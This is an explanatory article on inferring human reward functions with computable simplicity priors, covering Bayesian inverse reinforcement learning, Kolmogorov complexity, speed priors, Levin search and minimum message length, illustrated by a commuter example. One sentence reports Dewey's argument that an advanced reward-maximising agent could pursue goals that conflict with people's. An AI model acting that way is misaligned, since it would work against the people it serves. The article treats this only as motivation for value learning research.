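# Computable simplicity priors for inferring human reward functions

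## Inferring a person's values from behaviour and feedback

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring from an agent's behaviour which reward function the agent is trying to maximise. If the agent is a person, the reward function serves as a model of what that person values. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour equally well, so choosing one, or even ranking them sensibly, requires a further criterion. A simplicity prior provides one by giving more weight to reward functions with shorter descriptions. A computable simplicity prior is one that a real computer can apply.

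People can often show what they want more easily than they can write it down, which is the practical reason for inferring values from behaviour. In the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, Parr (2024) asks what a cyclist is optimising, a question few cyclists could answer. The method also works at scale. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is its largest published real-world use. Researchers fitted a 360-million-parameter model to 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the result improved route quality by 16–24%.

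### States, actions, rewards and policies

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A state is the situation at a given moment, and an action is something the agent can do there. A reward function R assigns a number to each combination of state and action. The full description of a problem also includes the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each possible action.

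An action may pay off only later, so its value differs from its immediate reward. The value Q(s, a) of action a in state s also counts what the agent can expect afterwards if it acts as well as possible:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the best action in the next state)

Reinforcement learning computes a policy from a reward function, and inverse reinforcement learning does the reverse. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives the usual reason for inferring the reward function instead of just copying the policy: the reward function is generally the most succinct and transferable description of a task. A learner who has it can compute a new policy when the environment changes. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* gives a more far-reaching reason: imitation can at best match human performance, whereas a system that had learned what people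 care about could pursue it more capably than they do.

### The commuter with two routes

Suppose a person travels to work each morning by either a short route or a scenic one. Over 20 days, the person takes the short route on all 8 rainy days and the scenic route on 11 of the 12 dry days. The action is the choice of route, and the state is the weather and, optionally, the date. Today's route doesn't affect tomorrow's weather, so future rewards add the same amount to the value of both routes, and only the immediate rewards matter to the choice.

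One candidate reward function, "prefers short", gives the short route the higher number every day and matches 9 of the 20 choices. A second, "prefers scenic when dry, short in rain", matches 19. A third, "prefers whatever was chosen that day", has a separate entry for each date that gives the higher number to the route the person took, so it matches all 20.

Most people would immediately pick the weather rule and attribute the odd dry morning to a late start. It is hard to state the reasons for that judgement in a form a program can use.

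### Bayes' rule and two models of the person

Write D for the evidence, whether observed choices or answers to questions. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a reward function in the light of it:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D)

P(R) is the prior, the weight that R has before any evidence. P(D | R) is the likelihood, the probability that a person with reward function R would have produced this evidence. P(D) is the same for every candidate, so the learner can compare two candidates using only the product of likelihood and prior.

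The likelihood calls for a model of how people choose. A perfect optimiser is too strict a model, since a single short trip on a dry day would rule out the weather rule for good. The usual alternative is noisy choice, also known as Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / [sum of exp(β Q(s, a′)) over all available actions a′]

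The positive number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is near zero, the choices are close to random, and when it is very large, the person almost never takes an inferior action. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the person follows the same policy throughout, so they can multiply the probabilities of the separate choices to get the probability of the whole record.

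Economists derived the same formula from a different assumption. In the dynamic discrete choice models that Rawat and Rust survey, the person chooses optimally, and the choices look random only because the observer cannot see everything the person sees. The commuter's odd dry morning need not be a mistake, then, because the commuter may have had an early meeting. The formula is the same under both explanations, but the difference may matter to someone who wants to know what the commuter values.

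Feedback often takes the form of pairwise comparisons: a person looks at two outcomes, or two whole courses of events, and says which is better. The standard model here is the Bradley–Terry model. With R(A) for the total reward of option A,

P(A preferred to B | R) = exp(β R(A)) / [exp(β R(A)) + exp(β R(B))]

This is the noisy choice model with two options. Dividing through by the numerator gives 1 / (1 + exp(−β [R(A) − R(B)])), so the answer depends on the two rewards only through their difference.

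### What the evidence leaves open

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, used the term degeneracy for the central difficulty, which is that any observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions. The extreme case is a constant reward. If every action in every state earns the same reward, all policies earn the same total, so every policy is optimal. The commuter's behaviour on all 20 days would therefore be optimal even if the commuter had no preferences.

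Rescaling creates a milder ambiguity, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, does not change what is optimal. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) regard this ambiguity as unproblematic because the order of preference stays the same.

Noisy choice solves some of this problem. When two actions have equal value, the formula gives them equal probability, so a constant reward now implies that the person is equally likely to choose either option each morning, and 8 short trips on 8 rainy days count against it. For this reason, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object to the common use of the constant reward as proof that behaviour can't identify a reward. They work with a close relative of noisy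 choice, the maximum-entropy model, in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its behaviour random. They prove that if each action has one certain result and the starting state is fixed, behaviour determines the reward of every whole course of action up to a constant.

The guarantee does not extend to environments with random transitions. In the paper's counterexample, the next state is completely random whatever the agent does, and one state carries 10 more units of reward than the rest. The agent cannot influence whether it reaches that state, so it behaves exactly as it would under a constant reward.

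The commuter example has the same gap. Adding 100 to the reward of both routes on rainy days describes a commuter who strongly likes rain, but it changes no choices, because the route doesn't affect the weather. Asking whether the person would prefer a wet morning on the short route or a dry one on the scenic route could reveal the difference. Demonstrations and comparisons therefore leave different parts of the reward function undetermined, which is one reason to collect both.

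The general form of this invisible change is potential shaping. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, let the reward depend on the next state s′ as well, and define the change as

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ assigns any number one likes to each state. Along a course of events the added terms cancel in pairs: what one step adds for arriving in a state, the next step subtracts for leaving it. All that survives is −Φ of the starting state, which the agent cannot affect. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contains an exact result for noisy choice. Two reward functions produce the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping and by shifts of reward among possible next states that leave the expected reward of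 each action alone. Scaling is absent from that list because the theorem takes β as known. A learner who must estimate β too cannot tell a commuter with strong preferences and a careless hand from one with weak preferences and a steady one, since doubling every reward and halving β gives the same probabilities.

According to Skalse and colleagues, this ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. For predicting the commuter's choices on similar mornings, a secret love of rain makes no difference. But Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that reward functions which agree on the observed behaviour may induce different policies in a new environment. For example, the 20 days of data fit both a commuter who avoids the scenic route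 in the rain to stay dry and one who avoids it because the view is poor under cloud. If the city builds a roof over the route, the first commuter will take it in all weathers, while the second will still avoid it when it is cloudy.

Armstrong and Mindermann note that a learner could resolve this sort of ambiguity by watching optimal behaviour across a class of environments containing every possible pattern of cause and effect. In practice, nobody will observe a commuter in all those environments. The method also assumes that the learner already knows the planner, the procedure by which the person turns rewards into choices.

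### Why the learner needs a prior

A learner that uses likelihood alone will choose the rule "prefers whatever was chosen that day". For equally strong preferences and the same β, this rule gives the observed choice the same probability as the weather rule does on 19 days, and a higher probability on the remaining one. But it makes no prediction for day 21, because it has no entry for that day. The modeller also writes it after seeing the data, so a rule of this kind would have had the highest likelihood whatever the record showed. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) describes the practical version of this problem, in which a reward function that matches an expert's behaviour accurately can become overly complex and break under small changes.

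In their own experiment, they simulated two kinds of traveller on a six-by-six grid, one fond of grass and one fond of rocks, and gave their algorithm ten journeys by each. It correctly inferred that water was forbidden to both, but it also marked as forbidden several ordinary squares that no traveller had visited. An algorithm has to make some assumption where it has no evidence, and here that assumption was a side effect of the scoring rule.

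A Bayesian learner makes the same kind of assumption, but has to write it down as the prior P(R), which others can inspect and dispute. As *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, the learner then keeps a distribution that gives some probability to every reward function compatible with the demonstrations, provided the prior did too. If the prior gave a reward function zero probability, no amount of evidence can raise it. The *Primer* also reports that researchers had so far made the method work only in fairly simple settings, such as small problems with discrete states.

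An Occam prior is a particular choice of P(R). If L(R) is the length in bits of the description of R, then

P(R) is proportional to 2^(−L(R))

so that each additional bit halves the weight, and ten additional bits divide it by 1,024. The weather rule needs one condition and two preferences. The date-by-date rule needs an entry for every morning, and its description grows with the record. An Occam prior therefore pulls against the likelihood, and the outcome depends on how many bits the extra entries cost and how much fit they buy.

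A modest argument for a prior that favours shorter descriptions is that there are up to 2^L descriptions of length L, and the probabilities of all descriptions must sum to 1, so individual probabilities must eventually fall as length increases. This doesn't establish the exact rate of decline or show that human values are simple. The prior assumes only that, of two reward functions that fit the data equally well, the shorter deserves more weight.

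What the learner infers also depends on the language in which it measures L. The ideal version uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the reward function, but no program can compute this length in general.

### Early forms of the idea

Ng and Russell already had to choose among reward functions. Their main rule was to pick the one that most sharply separates the observed policy from worse ones, rather than the simplest one, and they could find it efficiently by linear programming. They also penalised the size of the rewards, with a term written as −λ‖R‖ in Parr's slides, so that most states would have a reward of zero.

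Ramachandran and Amir later proved that, when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior. This prior gives a reward of r in a state a weight proportional to exp(−|r| / 2σ), where σ sets how fast the weight falls as |r| grows. Like 2^(−L), the weight falls exponentially, but with the size of the rewards rather than the length of their description. For example, a reward of 100 in every state is quick to describe but heavily penalised for its size, while a reward of 0.41729 in a single state is penalised little but takes several digits to write out.

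Ramachandran and Amir chose the prior to fit the problem. They suggested a Laplacian or Gaussian prior where most states should matter little, and a prior with peaks at both extremes for tasks with a few goals. For adventure games, they built a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states, because a locked door stops mattering once the player has the treasure. In tests on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using somewhat suboptimal simulated experts, their method came substantially closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's. Those tests used a uniform prior, so the improvement can't be attributed to simplicity.

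Dewey's *Learning what to value* (2011) extended the question from modelling experts to designing advanced agents. Dewey argued that a highly intelligent agent built to maximise a reward signal would often pursue goals that conflict with people's, and instead proposed value learners, which begin without knowing the utility function they should maximise and learn it from evidence.

In *Inferring Human Values for Safe AGI Design*, Sezener (2015) starts from the view that human values are very complex and hard to formalise by hand, and proposes a general framework for estimating a person's values from their behaviour. Sezener cites Dewey as well as Ng and Russell. The paper also cites Solomonoff's 1964 formal theory of inductive inference and Schmidhuber's 2002 paper on the speed prior, a simplicity measure designed to yield computable predictions.

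## The ideal simplicity prior, its uncomputability and its time-bounded versions

An Occam prior needs a measure of description length, and the most general one comes from the theory of computation. It treats descriptions as computer programs, so an object, such as a number, picture or reward function, is simple if a short program can reproduce it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s.

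### Kolmogorov complexity

Fix a universal Turing machine U, which is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x is

K(x) = length in bits of the shortest program p for which U(p) = x

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare two thousand-digit numbers. One is a thousand 9s, which a one-line loop can print. The other is random, and a program that prints it has to contain more or less all of its digits. The phrase "a random thousand-digit number" is also short, but it fits a huge number of numbers and so doesn't specify this one.

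Every program must mark its own end, so that no program is the beginning of another. The weights 2^(−length) of all programs then add up to at most 1, so they can serve as probabilities. K depends on the choice of U. Switching machines changes K by at most a constant, but that constant can be large enough to alter which values a learner infers.

### The Solomonoff prior and its guarantee

Suppose someone feeds U with coin flips instead of a program. The Solomonoff prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x:

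M(x) = sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x

The sum counts only minimal programs, which would no longer produce x if bits were cut off the end. As Neth (2022) notes in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, a string can have a high prior because a short program produces it or because many programs do. Short programs usually contribute more to the sum, so Rathmanner and Hutter treat M(x) as roughly 2^(−K(x)).

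Up to a constant factor, M is also a Bayesian mixture. It averages the predictions of every computable random process μ, each with weight 2^(−K(μ)). (Strictly, the mixture also includes some processes that a program can only approximate.) Since 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x) is one term of that sum, and no term is negative,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x)

This property is called dominance, and it holds for every computable predictor μ and every x. Taking logarithms turns it into a bound on log loss, which is the sum of −log₂ of the probability a predictor gave to each outcome that occurred. An outcome given a probability of 50% adds 1 bit, and one given 90% adds 0.15 bits. On a data sequence of any length, M's total loss exceeds μ's by at most K(μ) bits plus a constant.

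M therefore learns to predict any computable process. If a 100-bit program generates the data without randomness, the probabilities M gives to wrong next symbols add up to at most about 100 × ln 2, or 69, over the infinite future, so they must shrink towards zero. For a random process, the expected squared differences between M's probabilities and the true ones also have a finite sum. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a complex image of about a million bits that appears repeatedly. The bound on M's errors starts at around a million but becomes very small after the image has appeared once, because the rest of the sequence only repeats it.

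This result may not show that Occam's razor works, since Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, doubts that simplicity contributes much to it. Any mixture that gives each process some positive weight w obeys the same inequality, with −log₂ w in place of K(μ), so it also eventually learns. The exponent K(μ) makes the bound tight for processes that are simple on the chosen machine, which is useful if the world contains many of them. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) offers a stronger defence, for a version of the method equipped with an oracle, a source of answers that no program could compute. Another predictor can outperform this version by at most the amount of information about the data that the other predictor contained in advance.

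### The same prior over reward functions

With K as the measure of length, the Occam prior over reward functions becomes

P(R) is proportional to 2^(−K(R))

where K(R) is the length of the shortest program that takes a state and an action and returns the reward. Combined with the noisy choice model, it predicts behaviour by averaging over reward functions:

P(D) = sum over all R of P(R) × P(D | R)

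If the commuter chooses noisily according to some computable reward function R*, and the learner knows β, then by the argument above the learner's predictions of the commuter's choices are at most K(R*) bits worse in total than those of someone who knew R* from the start.

That guarantee concerns behaviour and doesn't ensure that the learner will settle on R*. For example, the weather rule and the rain-loving variant that adds 100 to both routes on wet days fit every record equally well, so only the prior determines whether the learner concludes that this person loves rain. If the variant needs 10 more bits, the weather rule is exactly 1,024 times as probable, both before the first morning and after 20 years.

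Rathmanner and Hutter say that, from a purely utilitarian point of view, only predictions matter, not the models behind them. A value learner, by contrast, is built to find the reward function. If it used M directly, it could predict the commuter's behavior very well without ever representing a reward function.

### Why no program can compute K

Suppose, for contradiction, that some program computes K(x) for every string x. Say that it is 10,000 bits long.

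1. Write a second program that goes through all strings in order of length, calls the first program on each, and stops at the first string whose complexity exceeds 1,000,000. It prints that string.
2. The second program must eventually stop. There are only finitely many programs of up to a million bits, and each prints at most one string, so only finitely many strings have a complexity of a million or less.
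3. The second program is short. It consists of the 10,000-bit routine, a simple loop of perhaps 500 bits, and the number 1,000,000, which takes at most about 40 bits to write in a form that marks its own end.
4. So a program of under 11,000 bits has printed a string that, by construction, no program of a million bits or fewer can print.

This is a contradiction, so the routine cannot exist. A longer routine doesn't help, because one can raise the threshold, and a threshold a thousand times higher takes only about 20 more bits to write. The argument also works for finite tables of rewards, which can be written as strings.

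To check whether a 300-bit program for the commuter's reward function is the shortest, a learner can run all the shorter programs side by side. Some stop and print something else, but others may still be running after a year, and one of those might later print the right table. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually stop (the halting problem), and this makes both K and M uncomputable.

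Good estimates are still possible under the theorem. A learner can always show that a reward function is at least as simple as the best program found for it so far, but has no general way to show that nothing simpler exists.

### What happens if the learner stops early

A prior can be uncomputable in several ways. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, worked out which of these applies to each version of Solomonoff's prior.

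M(x) itself can be approximated from below by running all programs in parallel and adding each program's weight to a running total when it finishes printing x. The total never falls and approaches M(x), so it is always a lower bound, but nobody knows how far it is from M(x).

Predictions are harder to approximate than M itself. The probability that the next symbol is 1, after the data x, is the ratio M(x1) / M(x). The estimates of both numbers increase as the computation proceeds, so the estimated ratio can rise and fall. It eventually converges, which makes the ratio limit computable, but Leike and Hutter proved that no procedure approximates it from below. They describe a program for such a quantity as an anytime algorithm. One can stop it at any time and read off a preliminary answer, which will be close to the truth if the program has run for long enough, but nobody knows how long that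 is.

| Level | How the estimates behave | Example | What one has on stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computable | They reach any precision one asks for | Time-bounded complexities | An answer with a known error |
| Approximable from below | They only rise | M(x) | A valid lower limit, with an unknown gap |
| Limit computable | They settle eventually but may swing first | M's predictions | A provisional answer with no known error |
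| Beyond limit computable | No ordinary program's estimates settle on the answer | On some machines, M without the programs whose output ends | Nothing reliable, even with endless patience |

Comparisons between reward functions have the same weakness as M's predictions. Suppose two reward functions fit the commuter's record equally well, and the shortest programs found so far take 120 bits for the first and 130 for the second. The learner should favour the first by 1,024 to 1. If the search then finds a 115-bit program for the second, the odds become 32 to 1 in favour of the second. The preferred reward function can change in this way even though the complexity estimates only ever improve. The learner cannot rule out another reversal, so it can't know when it is safe to act on the answer.

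Choosing actions raises a further computability problem. AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, uses a Solomonoff-style prior to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, shows that AIXI is not even limit computable. Versions that accept a slightly suboptimal action are limit computable, because they can take either of two actions whose values are almost equal, whereas AIXI may have to determine which is better.

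Leike and Hutter regard limit computability as the minimum requirement for an ideal, because an ordinary computer cannot approach anything beyond it. Sterkenburg objects that this is less useful than it sounds, because anyone who uses such a method must decide when to stop and announce a prediction. If a program makes that decision, the whole procedure is computable and loses the universal guarantee. If no program could make it, the method cannot be carried out in practice.

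The first half of that dilemma rests on an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Suppose a commuter has a copy of the learner's program, runs it every morning, and takes the route to which it gives the lower probability. If the learner is computable, so is the commuter's rule, yet the learner never predicts the route better than a coin flip would. Every computable predictor therefore fails on some computable pattern. M avoids this problem only because it is uncomputable, so the commuter cannot run it.

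How much this matters for value learning is debatable, because commuters rarely choose a route to defeat a prediction algorithm, and a method that handles every plausible kind of person would be good enough. Rathmanner and Hutter defend the ideal as a gold standard and compare it with perfect chess, which no machine can calculate but good programs approximate well. The comparison has a weakness, because a chess program can be tested by playing games, but no similar test can decide between reward functions that predict the same behaviour. Neth adds that two computable approximations to M may disagree for ever. Still, a learner that has to give up universality anyway can at least choose a measure it can compute.

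### Putting a limit or a price on running time

Computing K is impossible because some programs never stop, so the obvious remedy is to stop them. Choose a time limit t and define

K^t(x) = length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps

K^t(x) is computable. A program that contains x and prints it is only slightly longer than x, so if t allows enough time for printing, the learner needs to try only programs up to that length, for t steps each. As t grows, K^t(x) falls towards K(x). *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) lets the time limit depend on the length of x, so that longer strings get more time, and uses a machine that can simulate any other with little loss of speed.

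The drawback of a fixed time limit is that it excludes programs that barely exceed it. With a limit of a million steps, a 100-bit program that needs 1,000,001 steps is ignored, and the learner may compute a complexity of several thousand bits instead. Someone also has to choose the limit before seeing the data, without knowing how much computation the right answer needs.

Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, replaced the limit with a price:

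Kt(x) = smallest value of [length(p) + log₂(running time of p)] over all programs p that print x

Levin's *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026), first published in 1984, uses natural logarithms in the definition, but the idea is the same. Doubling the running time adds as much to the total as one extra bit of program. A 100-bit program that runs for about a billion steps (2^30) has a total of 130. A 120-bit program that prints the same string in 256 steps (2^8) has a total of 128, so it is preferred despite being longer. Under K, the 100-bit program would be preferred by 20 bits.

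The penalty for running time makes Kt computable without any fixed time limit. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) explains that Kt(x) is never more than the length of x, plus the logarithm of that length, plus a constant, because a program can simply contain x and print it. Once another program's length plus the logarithm of its running time exceeds this bound, the learner can abandon it, whether or not it would ever have stopped.

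For a reward function over finitely many states, x can be the complete table of rewards, and the prior becomes P(R) proportional to 2^(−Kt(R)). Writing out the table takes at least one step per entry, but this part of the time penalty is the same for every candidate. The rest of the penalty amounts to an assumption that people's values are reasonably quick to work out, as well as short to state. This assumption has some support, since a person can usually say within seconds which of two routes they prefer. It is less convincing for the values that someone would hold after years of reflection. The time penalty also has different effects if the learner must describe the planner along with the reward, because planning can take far more computation than looking up a reward.

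### The speed prior

Kt scores a string by the single program with the smallest sum of length and logarithm of running time. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior of 2002 is more like M, because it adds up contributions from all the programs that print x. It takes its weights from a procedure called FAST, which works in phases. In phase i, FAST runs every program p of length up to i for 2^(i − length(p)) steps. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 9-bit program gets 2. Each new phase doubles the steps given to each program and adds programs one bit longer. A program first finishes in the phase equal to its length plus the logarithm of its running time, rounded up, which is the same sum that Kt uses.

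Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that, up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's prior is

S_Fast(x) = sum of 2^(−2 × length(p)) / time(p) over programs p that print x

They propose a variant that follows Kt more directly:

S_Kt(x) = sum of 2^(−length(p)) / time(p) over the same programs

Without the division by time, S_Kt would be Solomonoff's M. Under both speed priors, the strings that no program can print within t steps together have probability at most about 1/t.

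For fourteen years, the only results on how well such a prior predicts were for data that came from a prior like Schmidhuber's. Filan and colleagues then proved the first general bounds. If the data come from a random process whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data), the extra loss of S_Kt over n predictions grows no faster than √(n log n), so the average extra loss per prediction goes to zero. On a deterministic sequence that a program can print in polynomial time, S_Kt and S_Fast each make only about log n errors.

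The difference between the two priors appears with noisy data, and human behavior is noisy. S_Fast counts program length twice. A record with random elements has no short program, because any program that prints it must specify those elements, so S_Fast in effect penalizes each of the commuter's odd mornings twice. For S_Fast, the proof that works for S_Kt gives only a bound that grows in proportion to n, which guarantees nothing. Filan and colleagues suspect that S_Fast actually lacks the property. On present evidence, S_Kt is therefore safer for a learner that uses the noisy choice model.

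Unfortunately, S_Kt is also much harder to compute than S_Fast. Filan and colleagues give methods for approximating both to any chosen accuracy, which take time exponential in the length of x for S_Fast(x) and doubly exponential time for S_Kt. With every constant set to one, a record of 20 yes-or-no choices would take about a million steps for S_Fast and, for S_Kt, a number of steps with more than 300,000 digits. These are upper limits, and faster methods may exist. But a version of Putnam's argument shows that neither prior is computable in polynomial time. If S_Kt were, then a sequence that always did the opposite of its prediction would also be computable in polynomial time. S_Kt would be wrong at every step of that sequence, but it provably makes few errors on polynomial-time sequences.

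When a program can print the data in polynomial time, S_Fast needs only polynomial time to predict the next symbol, while the method for S_Kt still needs exponential time. This makes S_Fast practical in some cases, but of the two priors, only S_Kt has a known guarantee for noisy choosers.

### Levin search and the cost of finding a short program

A learner may need only one short, fast program for a reward function that fits the record well, rather than the whole prior. Levin devised a search method for such problems, where one can check a proposed answer.

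*Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, introduces the method with just two algorithms. If one doesn't know which of them is faster, one can run both at half speed and finish in at most twice the time of the better one. Levin search does this with all programs at once. It can't give infinitely many programs equal shares of the computer's time, so it gives each program p a share of 2^(−length(p)), and it checks every output as it appears. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* states the resulting bound:

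total time ≤ 2^(length(p)) × (time to run p + time to check its answer)

This holds for every program p that solves the problem, so the best such program determines the limit. No other method is faster by more than a constant factor on all problems of this kind, but that factor can be very large.

For a 40-bit program, 2^40 is about 1.1 × 10^12. If running and checking the program takes a millionth of a second, the search may take up to 13 days. Checking a reward function means working out how a person with those rewards would behave and then computing the probability of the record. This is quick for the commuter, but in a larger problem, where actions affect later states, it might take a second, which would raise the bound to about 35,000 years.

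For a 1,000-bit program, the factor is 2^1000, or about 10^301. A thousand bits is only 125 characters of ordinary text, which is little room to describe what a person cares about. Better hardware barely helps, since a million computers working together can search programs only 20 bits longer than one computer can. A machine that had made a billion billion checks every second since the Big Bang would have covered programs of up to about 118 bits.

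A simplicity prior can be computable and still be infeasible to use, as is the case with Kt. According to *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (2022), a search in order of increasing Kt lists every result of complexity below k in time 2^k. This time is always finite, which makes Kt computable, but for a reward function with a Kt of 1,000 the search would take too long to finish in practice.

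*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) replaces the exponential factor with the square of the length of a formal proof of a fast program's correctness and running time. But the algorithm must first find that proof by enumerating possible proofs, so most of the exponential running time moves to the proof search. Practical systems avoid enumeration altogether. Nobody could have found the Google Maps model that Rawat and Rust describe by trying programs in order of length. Gradient-based training can reach such a model through many small improvements to the fit, but it doesn't guarantee that the result is close to the shortest description.

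Schmidhuber later built the first practical variants of Levin search. *Algorithmic Information Theory* lists the changes that made them work: adjusting the time shares during the search, training on problems of increasing difficulty, reusing routines from solved problems, and choosing the programming language carefully. The language matters because each extra bit needed to write the solution in it doubles the search time. If "prefers scenic when dry, short in rain" takes 200 bits in a general-purpose language and 20 bits in one designed for describing commuters, using the specialized language reduces the search time by a factor of about 10^54.

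## Minimum message length with a restricted language

Minimum message length (MML) starts from a language designed for the problem, whereas Kolmogorov complexity starts from a universal machine. Chris Wallace and David Boulton introduced MML in 1968 to sort a sample of things into classes. In *Statistical and Inductive Inference by Minimum Message Length*, Wallace (2005) recalls that he saw the task as Bayesian inference, while Boulton saw it as brief encoding, because a thing's class already implies part of its description. After some weeks of argument, they worked out the mathematics of both approaches and found that the results were essentially the same.

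### A message in two parts

Imagine a sender who knows which route the commuter took on each of the 20 mornings, and a receiver who doesn't. Both know the dates and the weather, and they have agreed on a code in advance. The sender transmits a reward function, followed by the choices in a code that would be the most efficient one if that reward function were correct. Makalic and Schmidt (2022), in *Introduction to minimum message length inference*, call the statement of the hypothesis the assertion and the encoded data the detail. MML chooses the hypothesis H that minimises

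length of assertion + length of detail = length(H) + length(D given H)

An efficient code gives an event of probability p a codeword of −log₂ p bits, so likely events have short codewords. The detail therefore takes −log₂ P(D | H) bits. A more complicated hypothesis is preferred only if it shortens the detail by more than it lengthens the assertion.

If the code for hypotheses is efficient too, stating H takes −log₂ P(H) bits, and the total is

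−log₂ P(H) − log₂ P(D | H) = −log₂ [P(H) × P(D | H)]

By Bayes' rule, the product in the brackets is proportional to P(H | D), so when the candidates form a discrete list, the hypothesis with the shortest message has the highest posterior probability. If one hypothesis's message is d bits shorter than another's, the posterior odds in its favor are 2^d to 1. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) uses this sum to choose among sets of logical rules.

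A code also defines a prior. If every sentence of the language marks its own end, the weights 2^(−length) can serve as prior probabilities, as they do for programs. Wallace and Georgeff (1983), in *A General Objective for Inductive Inference*, point out that the choice of language therefore determines both which hypotheses anyone can propose and how probable each one is before the data arrive. Someone who designs a language for reward functions has, knowingly or not, chosen an Occam prior over them.

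### The commuter's record in bits

Suppose the agreed language takes 4 bits to state "prefers short", 10 bits to state "prefers scenic when dry, short in rain", and 20 bits, one per date, to state "prefers whatever was chosen that day". Suppose also that both parties know the commuter takes the less preferred route on 10% of mornings. (In the noisy choice model, β times the difference in reward is then ln 9, or about 2.2.) Each choice that agrees with the reward function takes −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.152 bits, and each exception takes −log₂ 0.1 ≈ 3.322 bits.

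| Reward function | Assertion (bits) | Choices matched | Detail (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers short | 4 | 9 of 20 | 37.9 | 41.9 |
| Prefers scenic when dry, short in rain | 10 | 19 of 20 | 6.2 | 16.2 |
| Prefers whatever was chosen that day | 20 | 20 of 20 | 3.0 | 23.0 |

The weather rule beats the day-by-day record by 6.8 bits, or odds of about 114 to 1. Its assertion is 10 bits shorter, which multiplies the odds in its favor by 1,024, and the one odd morning divides them by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Each further odd morning would divide them by 9 again, so the weather rule would be ahead by only 1.4 to 1 with three odd mornings, and the record would win with four.

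The sender could also transmit the 20 choices directly, without a reward function, at one bit each. Wallace and Georgeff accept a message as an explanation only if it is shorter than the plain data. Of the three messages, only the weather rule meets that standard. The day-by-day record is 3 bits longer than the data, which makes precise the complaint that it merely repeats them.

The prices of 4, 10 and 20 bits are assumptions about the language, and a language with other prices could produce another winner.

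### How precisely to state a number

So far the receiver has known the error rate in advance. If the sender has to state it, they must decide how many digits to give. Extra digits lengthen the assertion, while too few make the code for the choices slightly wrong and so lengthen the detail.

Suppose a sender states a single unknown number θ, with prior density π(θ), only to within an interval of width w. The interval has a prior probability of about π(θ) × w, so naming it takes −log(π(θ) w) nits. A nit is the unit for natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits. Rounding moves θ away from its best value by up to w/2 in either direction, with a mean squared error of w²/12. This lengthens the detail by J(θ) w²/24 on average, where J(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of the data falls as θ moves away from its best value.

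The sum −log w + J(θ) w²/24 is smallest when w = √(12/J(θ)). At that width, rounding adds exactly half a nit to the detail. Substituting this width gives the approximation that Wallace and Peter Freeman published in 1987, here in its general form for d unknown numbers:

length = −log P(D | θ) − log π(θ) + ½ log |J(θ)| + (d/2) log κ_d + d/2

With several numbers, J(θ) is a matrix and |J(θ)| is its determinant. For a single number, κ₁ is 1/12.

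| Term | What it pays for |
|---|---|
| −log P(D \| θ) | Encoding the data with the stated values |
| −log π(θ) | Stating values that were improbable in advance |
| ½ log \|J(θ)\| | Extra precision where the data are sensitive to the values |
| (d/2) log κ_d | An adjustment for the shape of the rounding regions |
| d/2 | The average lengthening of the detail due to rounding |

For an error rate θ over n mornings, J(θ) = n / (θ(1 − θ)). With 20 mornings and a rate of 10%, the best interval is 23 percentage points wide, so the sender only needs to say which of about four intervals contains the rate. If all rates from 0 to 1 are equally likely in advance, naming the interval takes 2.1 bits, and rounding the rate adds 0.7 bits to the detail.

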